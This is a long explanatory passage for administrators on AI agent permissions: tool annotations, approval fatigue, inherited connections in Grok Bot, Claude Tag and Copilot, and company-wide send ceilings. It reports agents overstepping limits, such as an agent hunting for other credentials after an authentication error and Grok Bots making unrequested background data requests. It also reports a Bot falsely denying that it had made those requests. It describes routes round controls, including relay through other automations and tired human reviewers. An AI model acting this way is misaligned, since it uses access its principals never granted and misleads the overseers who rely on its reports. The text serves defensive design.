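Software can handle unreviewed tools by refusing every name that isn't on its list, but a listed tool is harder to decide about when nobody has described its risks. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's supplier attach optional labels, called annotations, that indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a tool has no annotations, the software should assume that it can change things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world, according to a March post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

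Those are fail-safe defaults, but they have no effect until the software that runs the agent applies them. The post reports that many suppliers leave annotations out and that agent software varies in how strictly it follows the cautious assumptions. An administrator can test her own software by connecting a harmless tool with no annotations and seeing whether the agent asks before using it.

Annotations may also be false. A supplier can label a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so a missing annotation is safer than a false one. The Model Context Protocol's current page on tools requires software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for programmers, advises never deciding whether to use a tool based on an untrusted server's annotations. Cautious software could still act on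 an unfamiliar supplier's warnings and ignore its reassurances.

Even accurate annotations don't reliably identify tools that send messages. Sending an email deletes nothing, so a supplier could fairly label "send mail" as non-destructive. Software that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would then send the email without asking. The label for tools that interact with the outside world would cover email, but it would also cover a weather lookup. The administrator therefore needs her own list of the tools that can reach someone other than the user.

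A model can also guess the missing labels. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify 120 tools by name, description and accepted inputs, then simulated rules that each forbade one type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. When Yan sent low-confidence classifications to the user instead, the misses fell to 11% and needless interruptions rose to 7%. The improvement was small because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence. The test also used ordinary descriptions, and a supplier who wrote misleading ones could probably cause more mistakes.

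### When the checking service or the credential fails

Some companies keep their permissions in a separate service that the agent's software checks before each action. If the service goes down and the software fails open, no rules apply until someone repairs it, and an attacker who can overload the service can switch the rules off. The software could reuse the last answers it received, which would keep routine work moving but would also apply permissions that the administrator has since withdrawn. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered checks for this reason. An hour-old answer is probably good enough for reading a price list, but the software should refuse to send a message without a current one.

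xAI offers large customers a check of this kind, in which the customer's own server allows or denies each request before it goes to the model. New installations start in "Shadow mode", which logs denials without blocking anything. This is a sensible way to try out rules, but a company that never leaves Shadow mode gets a record of its violations and no protection from them. Before relying on such a server, the administrator should switch it off deliberately and see what the agent does.

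A refusal should also include its reason. In Codex, a second model can review actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that if this reviewer takes too long, Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Whoever investigates the failure then knows whether to fix the reviewer or reconsider the action.

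The mail server itself rejects a call made with an expired credential, but the agent may then try to get around the rejection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that searched settings and configuration files for other credentials after an authentication error, without asking anyone. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment, where errors pushed agents towards more powerful tools. After an authentication error, the surrounding software should therefore end the task and notify a person, and the agent should have no access to other credentials.

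In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### How carefully people approve

Most of these safe outcomes leave the decision to a person, and there is now some evidence of how well people make it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article gave 93%. These rates don't necessarily mean that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands and an attentive reviewer might approve just as many.

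The same article reports a more informative controlled study, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers missed, while testers caught only six that it missed.

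Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in a test environment, with less to lose than a salesperson writing to her own customer. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so some of the decline could reflect differences between long and short sessions. Still, these problems would need to have had a large effect to account for a figure as low as 13.6%.

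The automatic reviewer did worse on harder cases. In a test reported in Anthropic's earlier article, a version of it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic doesn't recommend replacing careful human review with the automatic mode when the stakes are high, but it is difficult to get people to review carefully.

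Fatigue only partly explains why people approve actions they didn't ask for. In Yan's study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed every action approved these seven 40% of the time, though 18 prompts are unlikely to have tired them. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people did. But 12 of the 34 let it read private messages, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

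Another group of 35 wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up for approval. This can't be compared directly with the 40%, because this group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. But it suggests that "ask" is less cautious than it looks. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask". All the groups reported feeling in control.

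*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. The argument comes from modelling, not experiments with people, but Anthropic's figures can illustrate it. Suppose the software refers only the riskiest actions to a reviewer who is still fresh, and these include 60% of the harmful ones. At a catch rate of 17%, she stops about 10% of all harmful actions (0.6 × 0.17). If the software refers every action, and the harmful ones reach her after 50 prompts, she stops 5%. Both results are poor, which is a good reason to remove permissions the assistant doesn't need instead of requesting approval each time it uses them.

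Attackers may deliberately wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Better approval prompts should help somewhat. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For an email, the prompt can show the full address, the text, the attachments, and whether the company has written to that address before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. A salesperson on commission benefits from a quick reply, so the example company might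 require a second person to approve contracts, but not every quote, before they go out.

The same doubts apply to the company's drafts, because a salesperson who sends forty drafts a day is approving forty actions. She may read a letter to her own customer more closely than the testers read a command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests. This could mean that people pay attention when there is something to read, or just that plans are easier to disagree with.

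### How "always allow" becomes a standing grant

People who tire of approval prompts look for a way to stop them. When a Grok Bot user presses "Always allow", the Bot takes the action and saves a rule that lets similar actions run without asking. If the action was an email to one customer, the rule may also cover future emails to other people, although Auto Review can still block individual emails. Grok Bot can offer "Always allow" even on an expired approval card, where the rule would apply only to future actions. A rule lasts until somebody removes it or, once the user has 20 allow rules, until it is the oldest and a new one replaces it.

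Before Meta's agent gave a buyer his address, Matt Robb had chosen "Always" once, and such standing approvals are common. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one permitting anything written in Python. A user who writes that Python rule to avoid approving one small script also approves every Python script the agent writes while the rule applies. Claude Code's automatic mode suspends these broad rules while it is running, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

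Codex offers a much narrower option, letting the user override its reviewer's denial only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer also checks. Yan suggests a compromise in which, after repeated approvals for one recipient, the software proposes a rule for that recipient alone, while new recipients still require approval. This would suit the example company's salespeople, who write to the same customers every week.

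### When a missed message does harm

Failing closed is a mistake if silence does more damage than a wrong message. Suppose the example company sells refrigeration equipment and runs an automation that warns a technician when a customer's cold store is getting too warm. If the permission service is down at two in the morning, the automation doesn't send the warning and the customer's stock spoils. The technician would have lost only an hour's sleep to a false alarm. Similarly, many fire exits have electric locks that open when the power fails, because trapping someone inside is worse than possibly letting a thief in.

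The argument can be put as a comparison. Let p be the probability that a blocked message is legitimate, M the harm if a legitimate message doesn't go out, and L the harm if a bad one does. Failing open does less expected harm when

p · M > (1 − p) · L

For the cold store, the harm from a delay (M) is large and the harm from a leak (L) is tiny. For ordinary sales mail, the probability that a message is safe (p) may well be 99%, but failing closed is still better if a leak would do more than 99 times as much harm as a delay. That is plausible when a contract could go to a competitor. An attacker who causes the outage will also have bad messages waiting, so p may be much lower during a failure than on a normal day.

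The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to refuse the automation's message and pass the problem to a person. A small program without a model can page the employee on duty and show her the unsent warning, so she can call the technician herself. Her number and the wording of the page are fixed, so the page can't leak a contract to a stranger. The program must not depend on the service that failed. She may be asleep, so if she doesn't respond within a few minutes, the program should page someone else to keep the failure from going unnoticed in a log.

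xAI gives related advice about Grok Bot's routines. Users should decide what a routine does when data is missing or out of date, and tell the Bot where to report work that it has only partly completed. However, xAI also says that Grok Bot may ask whether to keep routines running after the user has been away for a long time, and may pause them if she doesn't respond. That is a sensible way to deal with a forgotten weekly summary. It would be dangerous for the cold-store alarm if the person who set it up had gone on a long holiday.

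For cases where nobody can respond quickly enough, the company can authorize the alarm in advance to send one fixed warning to one technician's number without consulting the permission service. This still satisfies the fail-safe default because the company has expressly permitted it. An assistant that writes its own text to an address it found in the mailbox has no such permission, so its message should wait for a person's approval even if the customer is in a hurry.

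## How does a new automation become able to send without anyone deciding it?

Somebody decided that the cold-store alarm should send its warning, but many automations can send messages without anyone having decided that they should. A new agent, scheduled routine or background job usually starts inside something that already has permissions, such as a user's account or a Slack channel, and can use those permissions immediately.

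Suppose a salesperson at the example company sets up an agent to collect news about competitors every morning. She doesn't connect it to her email, and the administrator never hears about it. The agent may still be able to send email, depending on what it shares with her existing agents.

### Agents that share a computer

Shane Mac, an executive, had two Grok Bots. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" was connected to his company's Slack. Mint reports that he had used Grok Bot since August without trouble. In October 2026, an employee sent him a screenshot of a message in a team channel that showed his checking and savings balances, construction costs for a house, and regular payments for Netflix and car insurance.

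Accounts differ on how the information reached Slack. Mint says the agent confused two chat groups with similar names, and quotes Mac's explanation that it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, citing a report by the German magazine t3n, says the finance Bot had no access to Slack but could communicate with the Bot that did. By this account, the second Bot took the title "CFO" as a reason to post in the executives' channel, where colleagues could read the message for about two hours. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer.

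The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the finance Bot used the Slack connection itself, separate credentials would have prevented the leak. If it handed its report to the other Bot, the balances would have reached Slack even if both Bots had exactly the right credentials, so Mac would have needed a limit on what one Bot could pass to another.

In either case, the two Bots were less separate than Mac believed. xAI says all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its files, browser sessions and command-line credentials, and warns, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem, but xAI's page still carried this warning in late November.

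If the salesperson's news agent is a Grok Bot, it can therefore use whatever her earlier Bots left on that computer. If she once signed in to her webmail there so another Bot could sort her messages, the news Bot can open the same browser session and write to a customer, although nobody gave it a mail connector. Auto Review, xAI's check on each action, might stop the message, but the Bot has the authority to send it. Deleting the older Bot wouldn't help, because xAI says the shared files and browser sessions remain. She would have to sign out of her webmail on the shared computer.

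### Check-ins that nobody scheduled

Mac created both of his agents, but an automation can also arrive as a feature of a product that a company already uses. NewCore, which sells security controls for AI agents, gave its employees Grok Bot accounts connected to their work apps. It routed the Bots' requests through its own gateway, which it also sells. NewCore reported in a press release, *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), that two Bots made 31 requests over five days while nobody was talking to them. The requests were for calendars, email, Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub and the note-taking service Notion.

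The gateway held the requests for the owner's approval and refused them after three minutes without an answer. It blocked all 31, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, so the Bots never received the data.

Both Bots first tried to read a calendar about four hours after setup. NewCore had set up the second Bot to confirm what it had seen with the first. The second Bot's owner gave it real work, approved each read individually and turned down four offers to continue the work on a schedule. According to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*, the offers included a morning summary and a nightly count of code changes. The Bot replied that it would stop offering. The conversation ended at 4:14 that afternoon, and at 7:46 the next morning the owner received a notification that the Bot wanted to read the calendar. Requests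 for the other apps followed.

When asked, the Bot denied having contacted any of these apps. According to SocialMag, NewCore said the background activity was probably missing from the history available to the model, so the false answer may not have been an attempt to deceive. An administrator who wants to know what an agent did overnight should therefore check a log kept outside the agent.

xAI's reply is known mainly through NewCore, which says that support staff confirmed that the requests came from a built-in check-in feature and that nobody could turn it off. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that NewCore contacted support on 4 November. Eight days later, xAI added a "proactive messages" switch for administrators, but left the feature on by default. The company did not respond to Ubergizmo's request for comment.

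NewCore has a commercial interest in these findings, since they suggest that companies need a gateway like its own. It calls the requests unauthorised, but xAI's documentation described a Bot that checks in on its own. New users also saw a message that the Bot keeps working while they are away and uses connected apps. Ubergizmo says this message scrolled off the screen quickly and did not ask for consent. The new switch is good evidence that the check-ins were real. The figure of 31 is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because every request failed and a Bot whose first request succeeded might have made more or fewer.

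All 31 requests were attempts to read, but the same connections could also send email and change calendar entries (Heaton, 2026, *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*). Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, citing Dark Reading, adds that they could post to Slack. According to Ubergizmo, the Bot asks for permission before it changes anything in an app. That makes an unapproved message less likely, but xAI's software provides this protection, not the connection.

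The connection treated requests from an employee and requests started by xAI's servers the same way. An OAuth scope specifies what an app may do, but not who has to ask for it. When an employee connected her mailbox to ask the Bot questions, she also connected it to every background feature that xAI had built or would build later. Her refusals in the chat couldn't change this, because the check-ins started outside it.

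### Inherited connections in Claude Tag

An administrator can create the same problem inside her own company while following the supplier's instructions. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, lets people in a Slack channel give Claude tasks by tagging it. In channels, it doesn't use anyone's personal connections. Instead, an administrator groups credentials, access to code and rules into a bundle and applies it to all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. Anthropic calls these three levels "scopes", but they are unrelated to OAuth scopes.

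The design starts with a fail-safe default. Anthropic says a bundle applies nowhere until somebody adds a place to it. Claude's requests to outside services also pass through a proxy, which adds a credential only when a request matches an administrator's rule. According to Anthropic's glossary, the proxy blocks any request that matches neither a rule nor a list of permitted sites.

Once the administrator places a bundle, however, it reaches every channel below that level, including channels that don't exist yet. She can also attach a bundle to a name pattern, so that it applies to every matching channel that Claude is in. Bundles from different levels add up. For a channel c, the available connections are

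A(c) = S ∪ W ∪ N ∪ C

where S comes from the bundles placed on all of Slack, W from those on the channel's workspace, N from those attached to matching names, and C from those placed on the channel itself.

Suppose the example company has a Slack workspace for its sales team, and the administrator has placed three bundles over several months. A salesperson creates a public channel called "deal-harbour" to discuss a new customer. Nobody places a bundle on this channel, so C is empty.

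| Source | What the administrator placed there | Her reason at the time |
|---|---|---|
| All of Slack (S) | Read the price lists | Everybody needs them |
| Sales workspace (W) | Read customer records; send mail | Several sales channels confirm orders by email |
| Names that start with "deal-" (N) | Read contracts | Salespeople check old terms during negotiations |
| The channel itself (C) | Nothing | Nobody has considered this channel |
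| "deal-harbour" in total (A) | Read price lists, customer records and contracts; send mail | None |

Claude joins the channel automatically because Anthropic also treats the name pattern as an instruction to join matching public channels. There, Claude can both read contracts and send mail, although no single bundle allows both. Each of the administrator's three decisions was reasonable. If the customer records include emails from customers, the channel also has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate externally.

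The salesperson can then ask Claude to email the customer a summary of the negotiations every Friday. Anyone in a channel can ask for such a routine, and it runs with the channel's connections instead of its creator's. The routine can therefore send email as soon as it's created, without the administrator having to take part, even if the salesperson couldn't have used that mail account or opened those contracts herself.

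She also can't solve this by removing a bundle from "deal-harbour", because the permission to send comes from the workspace. Bundles normally add up, but if two contain credentials for the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrowest level and doesn't try the other if the service rejects the request. A read-only mail credential on the channel should therefore override the one that can send. But she would have to add one to every new channel, and Claude could still send from any channel she forgot.

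Renaming a channel can trigger the inheritance, just as creating one does. If somebody renames "harbour-lunch" to "deal-lunch", the channel receives the contracts bundle. Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can move it into or out of a pattern. A group direct message also receives the bundles for its workspace and for all of Slack. People gain access in a similar way when they join a public channel, since they can ask Claude to use whatever it has there. Anthropic advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels and out of broad patterns, which reduces the risk as long as they recognise "send mail" as a powerful credential.

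### What a separate identity changes

Claude no longer acts with the permissions of whoever tags it, as it did in the earlier version of Anthropic's Slack app, which linked each user's own account. That arrangement is awkward for a shared agent, because several people may contribute to one task and a routine may run when none of them is present. Fortune (2026) reports that with a single Claude identity, employees can hand half-finished tasks to one another.

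A separate identity also has a security advantage, according to *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) by Tenable, a security company that has a partnership with Anthropic. People who act through Claude in a channel can't bring their own privileges with them, so if the chief executive tags Claude, it gains none of her access to the personnel files. Claude can write only in places the administrator has chosen, and the connected service can log the action under Claude's account. Grok Bot's background check-ins, by contrast, use the owner's credentials and identity.

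The disadvantage is that Claude doesn't check what the person who tagged it is allowed to see in the connected service. An employee who can't open a contract may be able to read it by asking Claude in the right channel, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. Companies can limit who may direct Claude by requiring people to log in and assigning them roles. Anthropic also plans to add checks on individual users' permissions, which companies could use in addition to the agent's own permissions.

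For some services, the identity is also less separate than it sounds. Tenable found that for connectors such as Google Drive, a bundle reuses the credential of the administrator who connected the service. If the example company's administrator connects her own Drive account, every channel that receives the bundle may be able to use her access. She should connect a separate account created for Claude, with access only to the folders it needs. A routine in a new channel would still inherit permissions, but only those of that account.

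### Connectors, tools and agents that arrive later

A supplier's default can also extend the authority of assistants that a company has already set up. Microsoft's federated connectors let Copilot look up data in other companies' services using the employee's identity. According to Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default*, Microsoft turned them all on for everyone with a Copilot licence and will do the same with any it adds. An administrator who found nothing worrying in the list in April therefore also accepted every connector added later.

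These connectors mainly read data, but if an employee asks about a customer's late payments, the search may reveal information about the customer to the outside service's operator. According to Topedia, Microsoft's usual data protection terms don't cover the data these connectors access.

Microsoft later let administrators reverse the default, so that every connector, including future ones, stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people. At first this required a typed command. Microsoft announced that it would retire the command in August 2026 and move the control to a different setting in October. Administrators who used the command should check that the new setting still keeps new connectors off.

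Employees can add connections too. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted by Heaton, a user can by default let an app access her mailbox. The salesperson who clicks "Allow" does make a decision, but probably while thinking about one task. Administrators can require their own approval for these requests, or let users approve only low-risk permissions for apps from verified publishers.

A new tool on a server that the company has already approved would have the same effect as a new connector. If the administrator approved the whole server rather than each tool, the agent's software may offer a new "send" tool to every agent connected to that server. Documented cases of harm from this are hard to find. Similarly, when an administrator adds a connector to a channel in Claude Tag, people can use it even in conversations that started earlier, if they ask for the service by name.

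An agent can also gain the ability to send when someone copies it. A public link to a Grok Bot lets other people copy its configuration, but not its owner's computer or logins, so the copy can't use the original owner's authority. Instead, the copy joins the new owner's shared computer, with all of her browser sessions. If the configuration includes an instruction to email its author a weekly report, the new Bot may now be able to follow it, even though the author had no access to her mailbox and she may never have read the instruction.

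xAI's Team Bots are shared more directly. Teammates chat with the same Bot, and any apps, secrets and files that its owner adds work in every teammate's chat. If the owner adds a mail account so that she can send invoices, the whole team gains a Bot that can use that account.

Agents that work together can extend each other's authority without sharing credentials. InfoQ (2026) describes Grok Bots that coordinate in a group conversation, including one that reproduces a software fault and passes it to another for debugging. If one Bot in the group can send email, the others may be able to send email just by asking it. Heute's account of Mac's leak fits this pattern. An agent that creates its own sub-agents can cause the same problem if the software gives each of them all of its parent's tools. Surapani and colleagues' principle that authority should only shrink when agents delegate would not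 be enough to prevent this, because a sub-agent with its parent's full authority could still send.

### Why creating an automation is also a grant

In all of these cases, the new automation gets the authority to send by joining something that already has it. The person who granted that authority was usually thinking of a different automation.

| What the automation joins | What it can use | Whose earlier decision made this possible |
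|---|---|---|
| A user's cloud computer in Grok Bot | Files, browser sessions and command-line credentials | The user's, when she signed in for another Bot |
| An account with connected apps | The same connections that the user's chats use | The user's, when she connected the apps |
| A Slack channel with Claude Tag | Bundles from every level above and from matching names | The administrator's, when she placed the bundles |
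| A company's Copilot setup | Federated connectors, including later ones | Microsoft's, when it chose the default |
| A group of cooperating agents | Whatever another agent will do on request | The user's, when she put the agents together |

An automation created in one of these places receives authority without anyone having to open a permissions page. Trimming the permissions of existing automations doesn't prevent this. The administrator may have checked all forty of the company's channels in January and found that each one needed its bundles. By June there may be sixty channels, including twenty with permissions she never considered.

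The right to grant authority and the right to create an automation often belong to different people. In Claude Tag, only an Owner can attach a bundle to a name pattern. But most of the company's staff can create a channel with a matching name, which gives that channel the bundle, and any member of the channel can then ask for a routine that uses it.

The company could also restrict channel creation, for example to administrators. Employees would then have to wait whenever they wanted to discuss a new customer, and the administrator would soon approve most requests without thinking about what Claude could do in the new channel. If the company removed inheritance altogether, somebody would have to connect the price lists sixty times, once for each new channel, and busy staff might connect their personal accounts instead. Inheritance makes sense for low-risk access that nearly every automation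 needs. Permission to send is different, because most automations can work without it and one wrong message may be impossible to take back.

The administrator can look for these routes by creating a test automation in each place where employees can create one. She gives it no permissions and asks it to send a message to an outside address she controls. If the message arrives, the automation inherited the ability to send. If it doesn't, the model may have declined to send it, so she also needs to check what the automation could have used to send it. For Claude Tag, each channel's page lists the connections that apply there and shows which level they come from. For a Grok Bot, she should also check which websites the shared computer's browser is still signed in to.

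## How can one inherited rule keep new automations from sending?

Closing these routes one by one isn't a lasting fix, because the next channel, copied agent or connector can open another. The administrator can instead set one company-wide rule that no automation, existing or future, may send messages unless a recorded exception names it.

Sending means delivering anything to someone other than the user. Posting a nightly summary in a team channel counts, but giving it only to the salesperson who asked for it, or saving a draft for her, does not. Because new automations inherit this rule, they have no permission to send even if the administrator doesn't know about them.

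### Grants add up, ceilings narrow

The Slack channel "deal-harbour" could send because it inherited all the connections placed at the levels above it. Under this rule, each added grant can only expand what an automation may do. A ceiling sets a limit on authority that no grant at a lower level can exceed. When several ceilings apply, an automation may do at most what they all allow, so adding another can't give it more authority.

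For an automation a, the effective authority is

E(a) = G(a) ∩ C₁(a) ∩ C₂(a) ∩ … ∩ Cₙ(a)

G(a) contains every action granted to the automation, whether by its creator, its channel or an account it shares. C₁ is the organisation's ceiling, and the other ceilings belong to the levels below, such as the workspace and the channel. E(a), the set of actions the automation can take, contains only actions that are in all of these sets. If C₁ contains no sending action, E(a) contains none either, whatever is in G(a). This holds regardless of who created the automation, where or when.

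The organisation's ceiling consists of two parts:

C₁(a) = N ∪ X(a)

N is the list of actions that someone has reviewed and found unable to reach anyone but the user. X(a) contains the sending actions that a recorded exception allows for this automation, and is empty if there is no exception. Even with an exception, the automation needs a credential that permits sending, and a lower-level ceiling can still block the action.

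With such a ceiling, "deal-harbour" would still inherit its access to price lists, customer records and contracts, and would lose only the ability to send. If the administrator forgot an exception, the order confirmations would stop and somebody would soon complain to her.

### Forty automations and a copy

Suppose the example company has 40 automations. Fifteen have grants that include sending, but only three have a good reason to send without a person. The administrator records exceptions for those three.

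| Automation | Number | Grants include sending | Exception | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmations | 1 | Yes | Standard text to the customer on the order | Yes |
| Delivery notices | 1 | Yes | Standard text to the customer on the order | Yes |
| Cold-store alarm | 1 | Yes | Fixed warning to one technician | Yes |
| Others that inherited permission to send | 12 | Yes | None | No |
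| Others without that permission | 25 | No | None | No |
| Copy of "Order confirmations" | 1 | Yes | None | No |

The last row is the 41st automation. A salesperson wants to tell customers about a spring discount, so she copies the order confirmation automation and replaces its standard text with an instruction to write each customer a friendly message. The copy keeps the original's tools and mail connection. Without the rule, it would be the sixteenth automation able to send, and it might write to every customer the first morning it runs.

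With the rule, the enforcement point outside the model checks whether there is an exception for the copy's identity. There is none, so it refuses the first message. The salesperson sees the reason and the administrator's name, and the messages stay as drafts. She loses perhaps a day, and the administrator decides whether a model should write to all the customers at once.

The rule works well here because few automations need to send. If thirty of the forty did, the administrator would spend her time recording exceptions and soon stop reading the requests closely. A company in that position could limit the rule to messages that leave the company. This narrower rule would have allowed the Slack message that showed Shane Mac's bank balances to his employees, so the company should still apply stricter rules to automations with access to personal or financial data.

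### Breaking the conditions

The argument holds only if the sets in the formula match what the software does. N must contain no action that can send, every action must go through the enforcement point, X must start empty for each new automation, and automations must not be able to change N or X. Any of these conditions can fail while the settings page still shows the rule as active.

Suppose the supplier of the company's file service adds a tool called "create link", which opens a file to anyone who has the link. Because N lists only reviewed actions, the software treats this unknown action as sending and refuses it. If the administrator had instead written her ceiling as "everything except sending mail and posting messages", the copied automation could immediately use the new tool to publish a price list.

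A reviewer can still make a mistake. For example, they might add "search the web" to N because it only reads, even though it sends the search terms to an outside company. Tools such as "run code" and "click" are too general to classify, so they should stay off the list unless they run on a computer that has no stored logins and can't reach the internet.

The copy may also be able to bypass the enforcement point, for example through a browser still signed in to webmail. So only the enforcement point should be able to use credentials that permit sending, and the network should block connections that bypass it.

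A copy may inherit the original automation's exception, depending on where the software stores it. If the exception is a ticked box in the automation's settings, copying the automation copies the tick. If the software keeps a list of exceptions by display name, the salesperson could get the exception by naming her copy "Order confirmations". And if the copy logs in with the original's credential, the enforcement point can't tell the two apart. An exception should refer to an identifier that the system assigns and never reuses, and each automation should have its own credential.

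ChatGPT's workspace agents, which employees build for repeated tasks, need approval by default before they change anything, but the person who builds an agent can choose "Never ask" for some apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that duplicating an agent creates a draft copy, but doesn't say whether the copy keeps that choice. An administrator should duplicate an agent set to "Never ask" and check the copy's setting.

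Editing an automation that has an exception can do the same harm as copying it. If the salesperson had changed the text of the original order confirmations, the exception would still have applied because the automation's identity would have stayed the same, even though the administrator had approved only a standard text. She can prevent this by tying the exception to one version of the automation, so that any change suspends the exception until she has reviewed the change.

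Finally, an automation that can edit the list of exceptions can add itself. A company could allow this unintentionally by keeping the list in a shared spreadsheet that the enforcement point reads. An injected instruction could then cause the automation to insert a row. Administrative interfaces pose a similar danger. xAI's *Teams and enterprises*, a guide for administrators of Grok Bot, describes an interface through which programs can change team rules, network limits and whether Auto Review is compulsory. No automation should have access to the key for that interface.

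### Asking another automation to send

Even when all four conditions hold, the 41st automation may still get a message out through one of the three that can send. For example, if the order-confirmation automation reads its orders from a shared folder, the 41st can put a false order there. The enforcement point then allows the resulting message because the order-confirmation automation is permitted to send it. This is called relay, and the formula doesn't prevent it because E(a) covers only what one automation can do itself.

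Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such routes. Two agents "meet" if one can write to something that the other reads, or if they can message each other directly. Parisel counts a messaging link in both directions even when only one agent gives the other work, because the reply could contain an injected instruction. An agent's effective autonomy then includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach through a chain of these links:

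A*(a) = A(a) ∪ A(b₁) ∪ A(b₂) ∪ …

Here A(a) is what agent a can do directly, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the agents it can reach. If one of them can send, a is exposed to sending under this model. Parisel stresses that this is a cautious screening method. A link on the graph shows only that the first agent could influence the second, which might not obey.

To keep the graph manageable, Parisel includes only links whose influence potential reaches a chosen threshold. The potential depends on how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation. For two different resources, the distance is

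d = F · 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitive resources. For a link through a shared resource, the influence potential is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. In the paper's example, a link between Finance and Engineering has a potential of about 0.219, which equals the threshold. A real link between two agents in the same finance unit has a potential of about 0.014, so the graph omits it.

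That makes sense for finding combinations of authority that cross departments. It is less suitable for finding relay, because two automations in the same sales team are the most likely to share a folder. To find relay, an administrator should set the threshold to zero, which includes every link. The paper demonstrates the method only on an invented company with ten agents, so we don't know how many false alarms it would raise in a real one.

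The example company has a simpler option. A chain of any length must end in an automation that can send, so the administrator can concentrate on what those three accept. The order-confirmation automation should read orders only from the order system, where the copy can't write, and take only the order number from them. The cold-store alarm should react only to the temperature sensor. If the copy somehow triggered either of them, it would cause an unnecessary confirmation or a false alarm, but the message couldn't contain a price list.

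Some excepted automations will need freer input. Suppose the company later allows an assistant to send answers that other automations prepare. The software should then attach the identity of the original requester to each request and apply both limits:

E(request) = E(requester) ∩ E(sender)

The copy can't send, so its request fails even though the assistant could have sent the message. The software has to record who made the request rather than rely on the model, which could be misled. A note in a shared folder doesn't carry such a record, so the assistant shouldn't treat it as a request. Parisel's theory also requires the company to explicitly approve each pair of linked agents, which applies a fail-safe default to communication between agents.

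### What a written rule adds to an enforced one

The company could also give every automation the rule as text. In Grok Bot, an administrator writes Team Rules once, and they apply to every member's Bots, including new ones. Members can't turn them off. New Bots inherit the text as reliably as they would a ceiling, but whether they follow it still depends on the model. xAI says that these rules "guide a Bot" and refers administrators to Auto-review rules for controlling approvals. A rule that exists only as text can also be lost, as Summer Yue's instruction was.

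An enforced rule doesn't depend on the model to follow it or on a reviewer to notice that a new agent can send. Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities* explains that a builder can't use a blocked connector at all, so "there is nothing for a reviewer to catch" when the agent comes up for approval.

If an automation's instructions don't mention the rule, it may respond to a refusal by retrying, looking for another route or reporting that the mail server is broken. It may also plan a whole task around a message it can't send. A few sentences in every automation's standing instructions would help: "You cannot send messages. Save a draft and tell the user it hasn't been sent. If the message has to go out automatically, tell the user to ask the administrator for an exception. Do not try to deliver it another way."

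The administrator should write this text to match the enforced rule and change both together. If the text still says sending is impossible after she approves an exception, the excepted automation may refuse to send messages.

### Microsoft's older and newer connector policies

Microsoft has offered both an open and a closed default for new connectors in Power Platform, its tools for building apps, automated workflows and agents. Employees build these in an environment, a separate space that a company might create for one team or for testing.

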